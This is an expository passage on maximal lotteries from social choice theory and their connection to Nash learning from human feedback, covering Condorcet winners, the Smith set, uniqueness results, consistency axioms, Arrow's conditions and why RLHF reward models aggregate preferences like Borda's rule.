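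Wang and colleagues also seem to have been the first to connect this target with the old voting rule. In the 7 November 2023 version of their paper, they write in a single sentence that social choice theorists had studied the von Neumann winner as maximal lotteries, citing Kreweras and Fishburn. They could not have mentioned NLHF by name, because Munos and colleagues did not release their NLHF paper until the following month. In January 2025, Maura-Rivero and colleagues explicitly proved the connection for NLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, cite both Wang et al. and Maura-Rivero et al. for the connection, which seems fair.

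In the same month that the NLHF paper came out, other researchers at Google DeepMind, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), used maximal lotteries to rank AI systems in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. They treat each test task as a voter that ranks the systems by how well they perform on it. Their method computes a maximal lottery, puts the systems in its support at the top of the ranking, removes them, and repeats with the rest. Lanctot and Larson later co-wrote the paper with Maura-Rivero.

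For a while, papers still used different names for the rule. In January 2024, *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cited Kreweras and Fishburn but called the solution a *minimax winner*. A few months later, *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* took the name "von Neumann winner" from Dudík and colleagues. By 2026 the connection was well enough known that *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* stated it in a single line of its literature review.

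### Would people accept the use of chance?

The political scientist William Riker and the economist Roger Myerson objected to random voting rules in general, and their objection applies to using this rule in real elections. They argued that if the result depends on a die as well as on the ballots, it is not purely an expression of what the voters want.

Rivest and Shen think the claim that deterministic rules follow the voters' will more closely is backwards. When majorities are cyclic, any deterministic system elects someone to whom a majority prefers a particular other candidate. A rival system could elect that other candidate and otherwise copy the first system, and voters would on average prefer its results. No rival system's results would be preferred on average to those of a maximal lottery. This is a good reply, but it has limits. The rival system is also deterministic, so a third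 system can beat it in the same way. The argument also compares averages, while an election happens once and the losers have to accept that particular draw.

Rivest and Shen also point out that elections already use chance. In 2009, two candidates for the city council of Cave Creek, Arizona, tied and drew cards for the seat. A coin toss decided the mayor's race in Wendell, Idaho, that year, and dice settled a council seat in Sealy, Texas, in 2010. However, these were exact ties between two people. In a majority cycle, the draw can elect someone who lost a head-to-head comparison by a wide margin, and opponents will be able to prove it from the vote counts, so voters who accept a coin toss after a tie may not accept the result.

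Felsenthal and Machover were more cautious. In a passage that Brandl and colleagues quote, they argue that nothing could be fairer than such a lottery, but they question whether a society will accept so much reliance on chance. They expect the answer to vary. The free men of ancient Athens, for example, found it quite acceptable to choose officials by lot. They conclude that anyone who wants to introduce the rule must first consult the public, and perhaps educate it.

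Brandl and colleagues think that whether people accept the rule depends partly on how often it randomizes and partly on how voters feel about risk. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer a sure outcome to a lottery that is better on average, especially if the group votes only once. Brandl and colleagues therefore favour using the rule for repeated decisions, such as where colleagues eat lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. People could store their rankings and change them only when they wanted to. A group could also avoid chance by treating the probabilities as shares of a budget or airtime.

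Rivest and Shen recommend the rule for practical use, but they list some drawbacks. Voters and officials may find the game theory confusing, choosing a winner from a cycle requires dice or something similar, and it isn't clear how to audit the result efficiently. They offer a deterministic version, GTD, for people who object to chance.

Language models have a rough equivalent of GTD. Instead of sampling, a developer can make the model choose the most likely next word at every step, which tends to produce one of its most probable responses. A model that had learned the maximal lottery for the twelve annotators and always returned its most probable response would always return c. Seven of the twelve annotators would then prefer a rival that always returned b, which is the kind of defeat that sampling from the lottery prevents.

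## When the lottery is a single response, and how widely it spreads otherwise

If a prompt has a Condorcet winner, there is nothing to sample, because the maximal lottery returns that response every time. To see why, let c be the Condorcet winner and p any maximal lottery. By definition, p has an expected margin of at least zero against an opponent who always returns c:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,M(a,c)\ \ge\ 0.$$

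But c ties with itself and beats every other response. If p gave any probability to another response, the sum would be negative, so p(c) must be 1.

The size of the majorities doesn't matter here. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a response d beats three rivals by annotator majorities of only 53%, 52% and 51%, and the rivals form a cycle among themselves. The Nash policy still returns d every time. A cycle therefore doesn't make the policy mix its responses if some other response beats everything in the cycle.

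If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the lottery is mixed. A lottery that always returns a is maximal only if nothing beats a, which without ties means that a beats every other response. A mixed lottery needs at least three responses, because with only two, one beats the other and an opponent could always return the stronger one. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, add that NLHF still selects the Condorcet winner when the preference model gets the sizes of the majorities wrong, provided it gets the direction of each one right.

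### The Smith set

When there is no Condorcet winner, we can still rule out many responses. The *Smith set* is the smallest non-empty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. For the twelve annotators, the Smith set is {a, b, c}, and adding a fourth response that everyone ranks last would not change it.

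A maximal lottery never returns a response from outside the Smith set. Suppose a lottery p sometimes does. Let q be the lottery we get by drawing from p repeatedly until the response comes from the Smith set. (If p never returns such a response, let q be any lottery over the Smith set.) When p's draw comes from inside the set, it has the same distribution as q's, so the expected margin is zero. When p's draw comes from outside, q's response beats it. So q has a positive expected margin against p, and p is not maximal.

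Shi and colleagues call this property *Smith consistency*. Liu and colleagues proved it for NLHF assuming that no two responses tie, though the argument above also works with ties.

The lottery doesn't have to use the whole Smith set. Consider five annotators and four responses:

| | 2 annotators | 1 annotator | 1 annotator | 1 annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | c | b | b | a |
| Second | d | c | d | b |
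| Third | a | d | a | d |
| Worst | b | a | c | c |

Here a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. This cycle runs through all four responses, so the Smith set contains all of them. In the two remaining comparisons, c beats a and b beats d. Every majority is three to two except d's over a, which is four to one.

In the sign version of the game, a, b and c beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and d beats only a. The equilibrium returns a, b and c with probability one third each and never returns d. The support of this lottery is the *bipartisan set*, a name that Roger Myerson suggested. Liu and colleagues use the same pattern of majorities, with equal margins, to show that an equilibrium can leave out part of the Smith set.

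With the actual margins, that lottery would lose to an opponent who always returned d. Response d loses to b and c by 1/5 each but beats a by 3/5, so the opponent would gain 1/15 on average. The maximal lottery instead returns a with probability 1/5, b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 1/5. The support of the lottery based on margins is called the *essential set*, which here contains a, b and d. It leaves out c, even though no response has more first choices than c.

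The two sets can have no response in common, but Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, found only a handful of such cases among millions of simulated profiles. In most profiles the two sets were identical.

### Why there is usually one lottery, with an odd number of responses

Both lotteries in the example use three responses, and neither could have used two or four. When an odd number of annotators all have strict rankings, the maximal lottery is unique by Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton's theorem, and it gives positive probability to an odd number of responses. The uniqueness and the odd number of responses both follow from the margins being odd.

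Each margin is counted as a number of annotators, so a three-to-two majority has a margin of 1. The votes on the two sides of each comparison add up to an odd number, so every margin is odd. Some maximal lottery uses every response that any maximal lottery uses, because an average of maximal lotteries is also maximal. Let k be the number of responses in the support of such a lottery.

Any two maximal lotteries tie with each other. Since a maximal lottery has no negative margin against any response, its margin against each of these k responses must be zero. This gives k linear equations in k unknown probabilities, which have a nonzero solution only if the *determinant* of the k-by-k table of margins is zero.

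A determinant is a sum of products of the table's entries, so we can tell whether it is odd or even from whether the entries are. The table has zeros on the diagonal and odd numbers everywhere else. Replacing each odd number with 1 therefore doesn't change whether the determinant is odd or even, and it turns the determinant into

$$(-1)^{k-1}(k-1).$$

If k were even, this would be odd, so the original determinant could not be zero. The only solution would then be all zeros, which is not a lottery. So k is odd. If we leave out one response, the remaining table has even size and a non-zero determinant, so k − 1 of the equations are independent. All solutions are therefore multiples of a single one, and only one multiple has probabilities that add up to one.

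With an even number of annotators, ties can leave several maximal lotteries, but Brandl and colleagues show that the profiles with a unique maximal lottery form an open and dense set. This means that a small enough change in the shares of annotators never destroys uniqueness, and that when there are several maximal lotteries, an arbitrarily small change can leave just one. Brandl also proves in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory* (2018) that whenever the maximal lottery is unique, its support contains an odd number of responses, even if the number of annotators is even.

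### How many responses to expect

Brandl also calculates how large the support would be if majorities had no structure, with every margin drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. With n responses, each group with an odd number of members is then equally likely to be the support, with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three responses, there is a Condorcet winner three quarters of the time. With 21, there is one about once in 50,000 draws, and the lottery uses 10.5 responses on average.

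The same result implies that if there are 21 responses and a coin toss decides every majority, the chance that the lottery uses all of them is about one in a million. This casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the NLHF policy could preserve preferences for every response when there are many. They base the suggestion on the Smith set, which in random majority graphs almost always contains every response once there are many.

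Majorities that come from people's rankings are much less chaotic, because a response that beats one rival is also likely to beat others. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated profiles under a model called *impartial anonymous culture*, in which every way of dividing the annotators among the possible rankings is equally likely. The table shows how many responses the maximal lottery used with 501 annotators, in 100,000 simulated profiles per row:

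| Candidate responses | One | Three | Five | Seven or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.2% | 24.5% | under 1% | none |
| 11 | 48.3% | 43.9% | 7.5% | under 1% |
| 21 | 30.9% | 47.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |

With 21 candidates, the lottery spread over an average of 2.87 responses, or 3.18 in the sign version. Random dictatorship spreads far more widely. Brandl and colleagues point out that it gives every option some probability in almost all elections, since nearly every option is somebody's favourite.

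The lottery can randomize even less than these small supports suggest. In another example by Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 49 annotators rank the responses c > a > b, 48 rank them a > b > c, and three rank them b > c > a. The majorities form a cycle, so all three responses are in the support, but the maximal lottery returns c 94% of the time, b 4% and a 2%. The sign version returns each response, including b, a third of the time, although 97 of the 100 annotators prefer a to b.

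### Condorcet winners in elections

Real elections usually seem to have a Condorcet winner. William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley summarized 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 and concluded that Condorcet's paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon" (quoted by Brandl and colleagues). Seedig's *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (2015) reports that the Smith set very rarely has more than three members in real-world data.

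Theoretical models tend to give lower estimates of how often a Condorcet winner exists. The simplest is *impartial culture*, in which each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With seven alternatives, it still produces a Condorcet winner at least 63% of the time. Michel Regenwetter and coauthors argued in 2006 that impartial culture considerably underestimates the true frequency, because real voters' preferences have more in common. For the same reason, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker treat their simulated support sizes as upper bounds.

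However, Condorcet winners become rarer as the number of alternatives grows, even in more realistic models. *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions* (Brandt and Seedig, 2016) contrasts discouraging theoretical results for random majorities with much better results for real preferences. In simulations by Brandl and colleagues with 15 voters and a spatial model common in political science, the probability of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with 50. The lottery's support grows much more slowly than the number of alternatives, averaging fewer than four under several models with up to 30 alternatives.

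### From ballots to responses

A language model has far more than 50 possible responses to a prompt. Liu and colleagues study what happens as the number of responses, n, grows while the number of annotators stays fixed at three or more. Under impartial culture, the probability that the majorities contain a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches one exponentially fast. Even with three responses, about 6% of the possible divisions of annotators among the six rankings give a cycle.

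The probability of a Condorcet winner goes to zero more slowly. With m annotators, it shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three annotators this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. The intuition is that a response beats all its rivals only if no rival ranks above it for two of the three annotators, and each new rival is another chance for this to happen.

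Liu and colleagues prove the same rate for the more general *Luce model*, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. As long as no weight is more than a fixed multiple of another, the probability of a Condorcet winner still goes to zero.

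They conclude that NLHF will usually produce mixed policies, but this holds only if the panel of annotators is small. In the Luce model, an annotator prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of the weight as the score. If we asked enough annotators about a given list of responses, the cycles would disappear and the response with the highest weight would be the Condorcet winner. The exception is when weights are equal, as in impartial culture, because the margins then shrink towards zero but chance still determines which response is ahead.

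The cycles in this model are real if the panel members are the only people the model should serve, but they are mostly sampling error if the panel is a sample from a larger public. NLHF's preference model is supposed to estimate the share of that larger public that prefers one response to another, and it usually learns from many more than three people.

In the model, each new response also gives annotators another chance to make an odd choice. Suppose a good answer has 999 times the weight of each of a million strings of gibberish. Each of three annotators then prefers the answer to any given string 99.9% of the time. On average, about three of the million strings will still beat the answer by majority vote, so the answer probably won't be a Condorcet winner. Real annotators, however, would reject all the gibberish for the same reason. The simulations by Liu and colleagues match their predicted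 rate, but they cover only 100 to 400 responses and three to six annotators, and the best response never has more than about 1.65 times the weight of the others.

Their results are more convincing about reward models. As Shi and colleagues note, the probability that majority preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model approaches zero under impartial culture, because such a model rules out cycles. Even without cycles, an exact fit would be a coincidence. If 60% of annotators prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, the model fits only if about 69% prefer a to c. When the fit is exact and no pair ties, RLHF and NLHF without a penalty return the same response.

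How often a Condorcet winner exists probably depends more on what people disagree about than on how many responses there are. Suppose annotators disagree only about length, and each prefers whichever answer is closer to their own ideal. Then the answer whose length is the median ideal beats every other. Everyone whose ideal is the median or shorter prefers it to any longer answer, and the same reasoning applies in reverse to shorter answers. The economist Duncan Black published this argument in 1948, and it holds for any number of answers. It stops working if annotators also disagree about something else, such as tone, because there may then be no answer in the middle on both.

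Election evidence is therefore a reasonable guide for prompts where opinions vary mainly along one scale, as they often do in politics. It is a weaker guide for a request like "write me a poem", where people may care about many unrelated qualities. Even then, a long list of responses contains fewer real alternatives than entries, since many entries differ by only a word or two. Annotators will be almost evenly split between such variants, so cycles among them are likely but unimportant. A policy that mixes three phrasings of the same advice is a mixed strategy, but it doesn't give users a wider range of views.

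To measure cycles directly, researchers would need at least three responses to the same prompt and many judgments on each pair. They would only have to check the responses three at a time, because Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Small panels would make the results hard to interpret, because three annotators who each rank three responses at random produce a cycle one time in 18, even though the population they represent has no collective preference.

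Comparisons between whole models are easier to collect. A maximal lottery computed from votes on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, put all its probability on one model. We can't infer from this how often individual prompts have a Condorcet winner, since a model can win on average across prompts and still lose on many of them.

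## Merged electorates and groups of similar responses

Suppose a developer collects comparisons from annotators in Kenya and in Canada, and either country's data alone would lead to the same policy. It would be strange if training on both led to a different policy. It would also be strange if a response became less likely because someone added three rewordings of a competing response. Brandl and colleagues turned these two ideas into axioms and proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies both.

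### The axioms

Let f(R) be the set of lotteries that a rule returns for the profile R. Usually this set contains just one lottery. *Population consistency* requires that if the rule returns a lottery for each of two groups of annotators, it also returns that lottery for the merged group. If the groups have profiles R′ and R″, and the group with profile R′ makes up a share λ of the total, this means

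$$f(R')\cap f(R'')\subseteq f(\lambda R'+(1-\lambda)R'').$$

The other axiom is about *clones*, which are responses that every annotator ranks next to each other. Annotators may order the clones differently, but each ranks any other response either above all the clones or below all of them. *Cloning consistency* requires that the probabilities of the other responses stay the same whether the list contains all the clones or only one. It doesn't restrict how the clones share their probability.

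*Composition consistency* adds that the clones share it in the proportions that the rule would choose if they were the only candidates. Let B be the set of clones and A′ the list of candidates with only one clone, b, left in it. The axiom is

$$f(R)=f(R|_{A'})\times_b f(R|_B),$$

where R restricted to a list keeps only the rankings of the responses on it, and ×_b means dividing b's probability among the clones according to a lottery over B.

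For the twelve annotators with the cycle, the maximal lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Suppose we replace c with three versions of it:

| | 4 annotators | 3 annotators | 5 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c₃ |
| Second | b | c₂ | c₁ |
| Third | c₁ | c₃ | c₂ |
| Fourth | c₂ | c₁ | a |
| Worst | c₃ | a | b |

The probabilities of a and b don't change. The annotators rank the three versions in the same pattern as they ranked a, b and c, so on their own the versions would get 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Multiplying these by c's probability of 1/2 gives 1/12, 1/6 and 1/4. If there were only two versions and most annotators preferred one of them, that version would get all of c's probability.

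Random dictatorship selects a with probability 1/3, b with 1/4 and c₃ with 5/12. The three versions of c together have the same probability c had before, so the rule is cloning-consistent. But c₁ and c₂ have probability 0, although they would have 1/3 and 1/4 if the three versions were the only candidates. Only the five annotators who like c best influence which version users see under random dictatorship, while all twelve do under the maximal lottery.

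### Why maximal lotteries satisfy both

Merging two groups averages their margins. If p has an expected margin of at least zero against every lottery q in each group, then

$$p^{\top}\big(\lambda M'+(1-\lambda)M''\big)q=\lambda\,p^{\top}M'q+(1-\lambda)\,p^{\top}M''q\ \ge\ 0,$$

so p is also maximal for the merged group.

For clones, we can split the contest between two lotteries p and q into two parts. Let p(B) be the total probability that p gives to the clones. Let p̄ be the lottery that moves all of this probability to a single clone, and let p̂ describe how p divides it among the clones. We define q(B), q̄ and q̂ in the same way. All clones have the same margin against any other response, so it only matters which clone comes up if both lotteries draw one:

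$$p^{\top}Mq=\bar p^{\top}M\bar q+p(B)\,q(B)\;\hat p^{\top}M\hat q.$$

If p̄ is maximal on the short list and p̂ is maximal among the clones, neither term can be negative, so p is maximal on the full list.

Conversely, suppose p is maximal on the full list. An opponent could divide its clone probability exactly as p does. This makes the last term zero, so the first term can't be negative whatever q̄ is, and p̄ must be maximal. Or the opponent could copy p̄ and divide the clone probability differently. This makes the first term zero, so p̂ must be maximal among the clones. (If p never returns a clone, there is nothing to divide.)

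### Why no other rule does

Brandl and colleagues also assume four background conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if there are two responses and everyone prefers the same one, the rule returns it.
- **Continuity:** if the rule returns certain lotteries for a sequence of profiles, and both the profiles and the lotteries approach a limit, the rule returns the limiting lottery for the limiting profile.
- **Convexity:** if the rule returns two lotteries, it also returns every mixture of them.
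- **Decisiveness:** whenever the rule returns several lotteries, an arbitrarily small change in the shares of annotators can leave just one.

Describing a profile by shares also means that the rule treats all annotators alike and that doubling the size of every group doesn't change the result. Composition consistency implies neutrality.

With two responses, only majority rule meets these requirements. Random dictatorship, for example, fails them. If two thirds of the annotators prefer a to b, it returns a with probability 2/3. Now suppose two thirds rank three responses a, b, c and the rest rank them c, b, a. Because b and c are clones, a should get probability 2/3, as it does against b alone. But a and b are also clones, so the pair should get 2/3 and a should get two thirds of that, or 4/9. If a rule instead returns a with probability t when two thirds prefer it to b, the same argument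 requires t = t², so t must be 0 or 1.

A rule that returns several lotteries could avoid this argument, but only by returning every lottery over a and b. Population consistency and decisiveness limit such ties to cases where voters split exactly 50–50. Unanimity then ensures that the majority's choice wins.

With more responses, the proof starts from profiles in which all rankings are almost equally common. Brandl and colleagues write such a profile as a mixture of profiles that contain clones, which lets them reduce the problem to fewer responses. They conclude that the rule must return a Condorcet winner for these nearly uniform profiles if there is one.

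Now suppose that for some profile the rule returns a lottery that isn't maximal. Some response x then has a positive expected margin against it. Adding clones can make the lottery uniform. For example, if it gives probability 2/5 to a and 3/5 to b, two versions of a and three of b get 1/5 each. Brandl and colleagues then average over profiles in which the other responses swap places, and mix in annotators spread evenly over all rankings. In the resulting profile, x is a Condorcet winner, but the rule still returns a uniform lottery over several responses.

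The rule may return more than one lottery, so a single such profile is not a contradiction. But population consistency requires that if the rule returns the uniform lottery at several profiles, it also returns it at every mixture of them, and a dimension count shows that these mixtures fill a whole region. In part of this region x is the Condorcet winner, so the rule returns both x and the uniform lottery throughout that part. This violates decisiveness, so the rule can return only maximal lotteries.

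The rule must also return every maximal lottery. If a profile has several, each corner of the set they form is the limit of unique maximal lotteries for nearby profiles. The rule must therefore return the corners by continuity and every mixture of them by convexity.

### Borda, Condorcet and rules without chance

No rule that avoids chance can satisfy both axioms. Such a rule can still declare several responses tied, and Brandl and colleagues then treat every lottery over the tied responses as acceptable. Population consistency causes trouble for these rules even without clones. Consider nine annotators in two groups:

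| | Group 1: 2 | Group 1: 2 | Group 1: 2 | Group 2: 2 | Group 2: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c | a | c |
| Middle | b | c | a | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b | b | b |

Group 1 has an evenly balanced cycle, so a neutral rule must declare all three responses tied. In group 2, a is the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet-consistent rule therefore accepts a in both groups, and population consistency requires it to accept a for the merged group too. But the merged group's Condorcet winner is c, which beats both a and b by five to four. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies population consistency.

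Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict because the two groups have no maximal lottery in common. Group 1's only maximal lottery is the even mix of all three responses, while group 2's only maximal lottery is a with certainty. Population consistency therefore doesn't restrict the result for the merged electorate here.

Brandl and colleagues show that population consistency also conflicts with composition consistency, using six profiles over three responses, a, b and c. One profile is an evenly balanced cycle. In three others, half the annotators hold one ranking and half hold its reverse. In the last two, c is a clone of a or b, and every annotator ranks c below the response it clones. A rule that doesn't use chance must accept both a and b in all six profiles, and population consistency extends this tie to all their mixtures. The mixtures again fill a whole region, so the rule isn't decisive.

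These results bear on an 18th-century dispute between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. Borda wanted to give each option points for its place in every voter's ranking, while Condorcet wanted to choose the option that beats every other by majority. Later work showed that population consistency is the defining property of points rules like Borda's. These rules handle clones badly, whereas several Condorcet-consistent rules handle them well. Without randomization, we have to choose between the two approaches. Maximal lotteries combine Condorcet's majority winner with the consistency across electorates that distinguishes Borda's rule.

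### Which conditions the theorem needs

Cubing the margins preserves composition consistency, since clones still have equal margins against any other response after cubing. Population consistency fails because merging electorates averages their margins, and the cube of an average generally differs from the average of the cubes.

With three responses this makes no difference. The lottery for a cycle depends only on the ratios between the margins. If two groups get the same mixed lottery, their ratios are equal, and merging preserves them. With four responses, it can fail. Take two equally large groups in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 0.1, and add a response d:

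| Margin against d | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Group 2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Merged | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.2 |

With cubed margins, each group gets an even mix of a, b and c, because 0.3³ is more than twice 0.2³. In the merged group, cubing makes the two small wins against d negligible. Always returning d now beats the mix, so the rule has to return something else. The theorem therefore needs at least four possible responses.

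We can replace composition consistency with cloning consistency if we also require Condorcet consistency, which means that a Condorcet winner must always win. In this version, that requirement distinguishes the maximal lottery from random dictatorship, which also satisfies population consistency and cloning consistency.

Maximal lotteries don't satisfy a stronger form of population consistency, which would require that merging two groups that agree add no new maximal lotteries. For instance, the even mix is the only maximal lottery for the three annotators from the necklace example, and also for three others with the reverse rankings. When the two groups merge, every pair of responses ties, so every lottery is maximal. Merging can add lotteries only if the merged group has more than one maximal lottery, which is rare.

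The 2016 theorem describes electorates by shares, which makes it hard to compare with results about a fixed number of voters. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove it for finite electorates under slightly weaker conditions. First, copying the whole electorate must not change the result. Second, if the only annotator prefers x to y, y must not be the only outcome. Third, as the rest of the electorate grows, a fixed group must be able to do no more than break ties. Fourth, whenever several lotteries tie, it must be possible to leave just one by adding an annotator. Maximal lotteries exceed the fourth condition because they tie only when the number of annotators is even, so adding any annotator breaks the tie.

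Both versions of the theorem assume infinitely many possible responses, but a language model with a length limit has finitely many. Brandl and Brandt find that, in the 2026 setting, other rules can satisfy all the conditions when there are finitely many responses, though every lottery those rules return is approximately maximal. This exception seems unlikely to matter much for a language model, because its number of possible responses is enormous.

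### Adding and removing candidates

Developers can compare only a few of the possible responses, so the outcome shouldn't depend too much on which ones they list. If a lottery uses only responses that appear on both of two lists, *agenda consistency* requires the rule to return that lottery for the combined list exactly when it does so for each list separately.

Maximal lotteries satisfy this because a lottery is maximal if it doesn't lose to any single response on the list, and checking the combined list involves the same comparisons as checking the two lists separately.

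In their earlier paper on Arrow's conditions, Brandl and Brandt give an example with 100 delegates and four budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D loses to A and C by 80 votes each but beats B by 10. The maximal lottery gives A and B 1/6 each and C 2/3, and the delegates could use these probabilities as weights to blend the budgets. If D withdraws, the result stays the same. If the delegates would also choose this blend from A, B, C and a new proposal E, they would still choose it from all five proposals.

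Borda's rule lacks this property. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red first, green second and blue third, and three people rank blue first, red second and green third. With two points for a first place and one for a second, red wins with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2. If we remove green and count again, blue beats red three to two. We could instead keep the original points, but then the choice between red and blue would depend on where people rank a colour that isn't available.

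Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested this with a small language model and 2,048 simulated comparisons. The RLHF policy almost always returned blue when the options were red and blue, but red when green was added. The policy trained by self-play returned blue in both cases. This matches the theory, but the test is easy because blue is a Condorcet winner, so any Condorcet-consistent rule would return it.

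### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Arrow's theorem uses a related condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which concerns collective preferences rather than choices. In Brandl and Brandt's version, the collective preference between lotteries over a subset of the responses may depend only on how individuals compare lotteries over that subset. They also require that collective preferences respect unanimous preferences and treat all people equally.

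Adding up utilities violates IIA. Suppose we scale each person's utilities so that their best response gets 1 and their worst gets 0:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

Here a beats b by 4/3 to 1. If person 1's utility for b rises to 1/2, b wins by 3/2 to 4/3. But person 1 still prefers a to b, and person 2 still prefers b to a. If a and b were the only responses, we couldn't tell that anything had changed. To measure how strongly person 1 prefers a to b, we need a third response for comparison, but using one would violate IIA.

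Brandl and Brandt formalize this as a theorem. They describe each person's preferences by a function φ, where φ(a,b) is positive if the person prefers a to b, and φ(b,a) = −φ(a,b). For two lotteries, φ is the average of its values over all possible pairs of draws, as with majority margins. Expected utility is the special case φ(a,b) = u(a) − u(b). With at least four responses and a sufficiently varied range of possible preferences, their conditions can all hold only if φ, suitably scaled, is 1, 0 or −1 for every pair of responses. These are the pairwise-comparison preferences.

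With at least five responses, the collective preference must then be a positively weighted sum of the individual φ functions. Treating people equally makes the weights equal, which gives the expected majority margin and therefore maximal lotteries.

Brandl lists three impossibility results that no longer hold for pairwise-comparison preferences: Arrow's theorem, the conflict between population consistency and composition consistency, and a conflict between Condorcet consistency and giving people a reason to vote.

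### Does NLHF satisfy "Arrow's axioms"?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic voting system that satisfies Arrow's axioms, and argue that NLHF inherits their advantages. The uniqueness theorem supports this only if annotators have pairwise-comparison preferences, which don't reflect how much better one response is than another.

The result is different if annotators maximize expected utility. Brandl and Brandt show that if the collective preference must also have an expected-utility form, the conditions are compatible only when each person sorts responses into just two groups, good and bad. The rule is then approval voting, which counts how many people consider each response good.

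Arrow also required a collective ranking. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the maximal lottery as the top of a ranking of lotteries, but that ranking may not exist, because the theorem does not require transitivity.

The main text of their paper also defines IIA differently from the theorem, requiring that whether a rule selects a or b depend only on how people rank those two. Maximal lotteries violate this. For the twelve annotators, the policy is twice as likely to return b as a. If everyone moved c to the bottom of their ranking, a would become the Condorcet winner and the policy would always return it, although nobody had changed their mind about a and b.

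The same example violates the psychologist Duncan Luce's version of IIA, which requires the ratio between two responses' probabilities to stay the same when other responses are added or removed. Composition consistency guarantees this only when the two responses are clones and the responses added or removed are outside their group.

NLHF's way of comparing policies satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions if annotators don't care about the strength of their preferences. Separately, the equilibrium policy is still an equilibrium after removing responses it never returns.

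### Pooling groups of annotators

For a developer, population consistency means that pooling groups of annotators is safe when they would lead to the same policy. The relative sizes of the groups then don't matter. If the groups would lead to different policies, the axiom doesn't say what should happen, and the pooled policy can be one that neither group would get alone. Suppose each of two groups has five annotators:

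| | Group 1: 3 | Group 1: 2 | Group 2: 3 | Group 2: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | c | b | c |
| Middle | c | a | c | b |
| Worst | b | b | a | a |

Group 1 alone would get a, and group 2 alone would get b. Together they get c, which beats each of the other responses by seven to three. This seems a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks c first or second. But if group 1 supplied more than five sixths of the annotators, the policy would always return a.

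Even when groups agree, the result assumes that they contribute to every comparison in the same proportions. Suppose one group has the same mix of preferences as the twelve annotators. In a second group, half the people have that mix too, and the rest are split evenly among all six rankings. This halves all the second group's margins, so both groups get the same lottery. But suppose the second group labels every comparison between b and c, and the first group labels all the others. The margin of b over c falls from 1/6 to 1/12, while the other two stay the same. The probabilities of a, b and c then change from about 17%, 33% and 50% to 9%, 36% and 55%, a lottery that neither group would get alone. Developers can avoid this by giving every group the same mix of comparisons, or by weighting the answers so that each group counts equally on every pair.

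## What reward models do instead

When annotators want different things, RLHF in effect scores responses by Borda's rule, which gives a response one point each time an annotator ranks it above another response.

### Why the scores follow Borda's rule

The *Borda score* of a response is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues prove the connection in an idealized setting, where the developer knows the exact share P(y ≻ z) of annotators who prefer y to z, and the reward model can give every response any score. Let D(y) be the probability of drawing response y when the developer picks candidates to compare. If both responses in a pair come from D, the Bradley–Terry loss is

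$$L(r)=-\sum_{y,z}D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Working this out for r(y) gives

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_z D(z)\,P(y\succ z).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y (counting a comparison of y with itself as a tie). The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y. This average is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so r ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

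The proof uses only the shares, so it also holds for annotators who contradict themselves. It assumes that the scores that minimize the loss are finite. This assumption fails if everyone prefers one response to all the others, because the loss keeps falling as that response's score grows, but the response still ranks first.

Ernst Zermelo derived the key equation in the 1920s. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the training data, such as who is answering. They prove that RLHF combines these contexts by Borda count.

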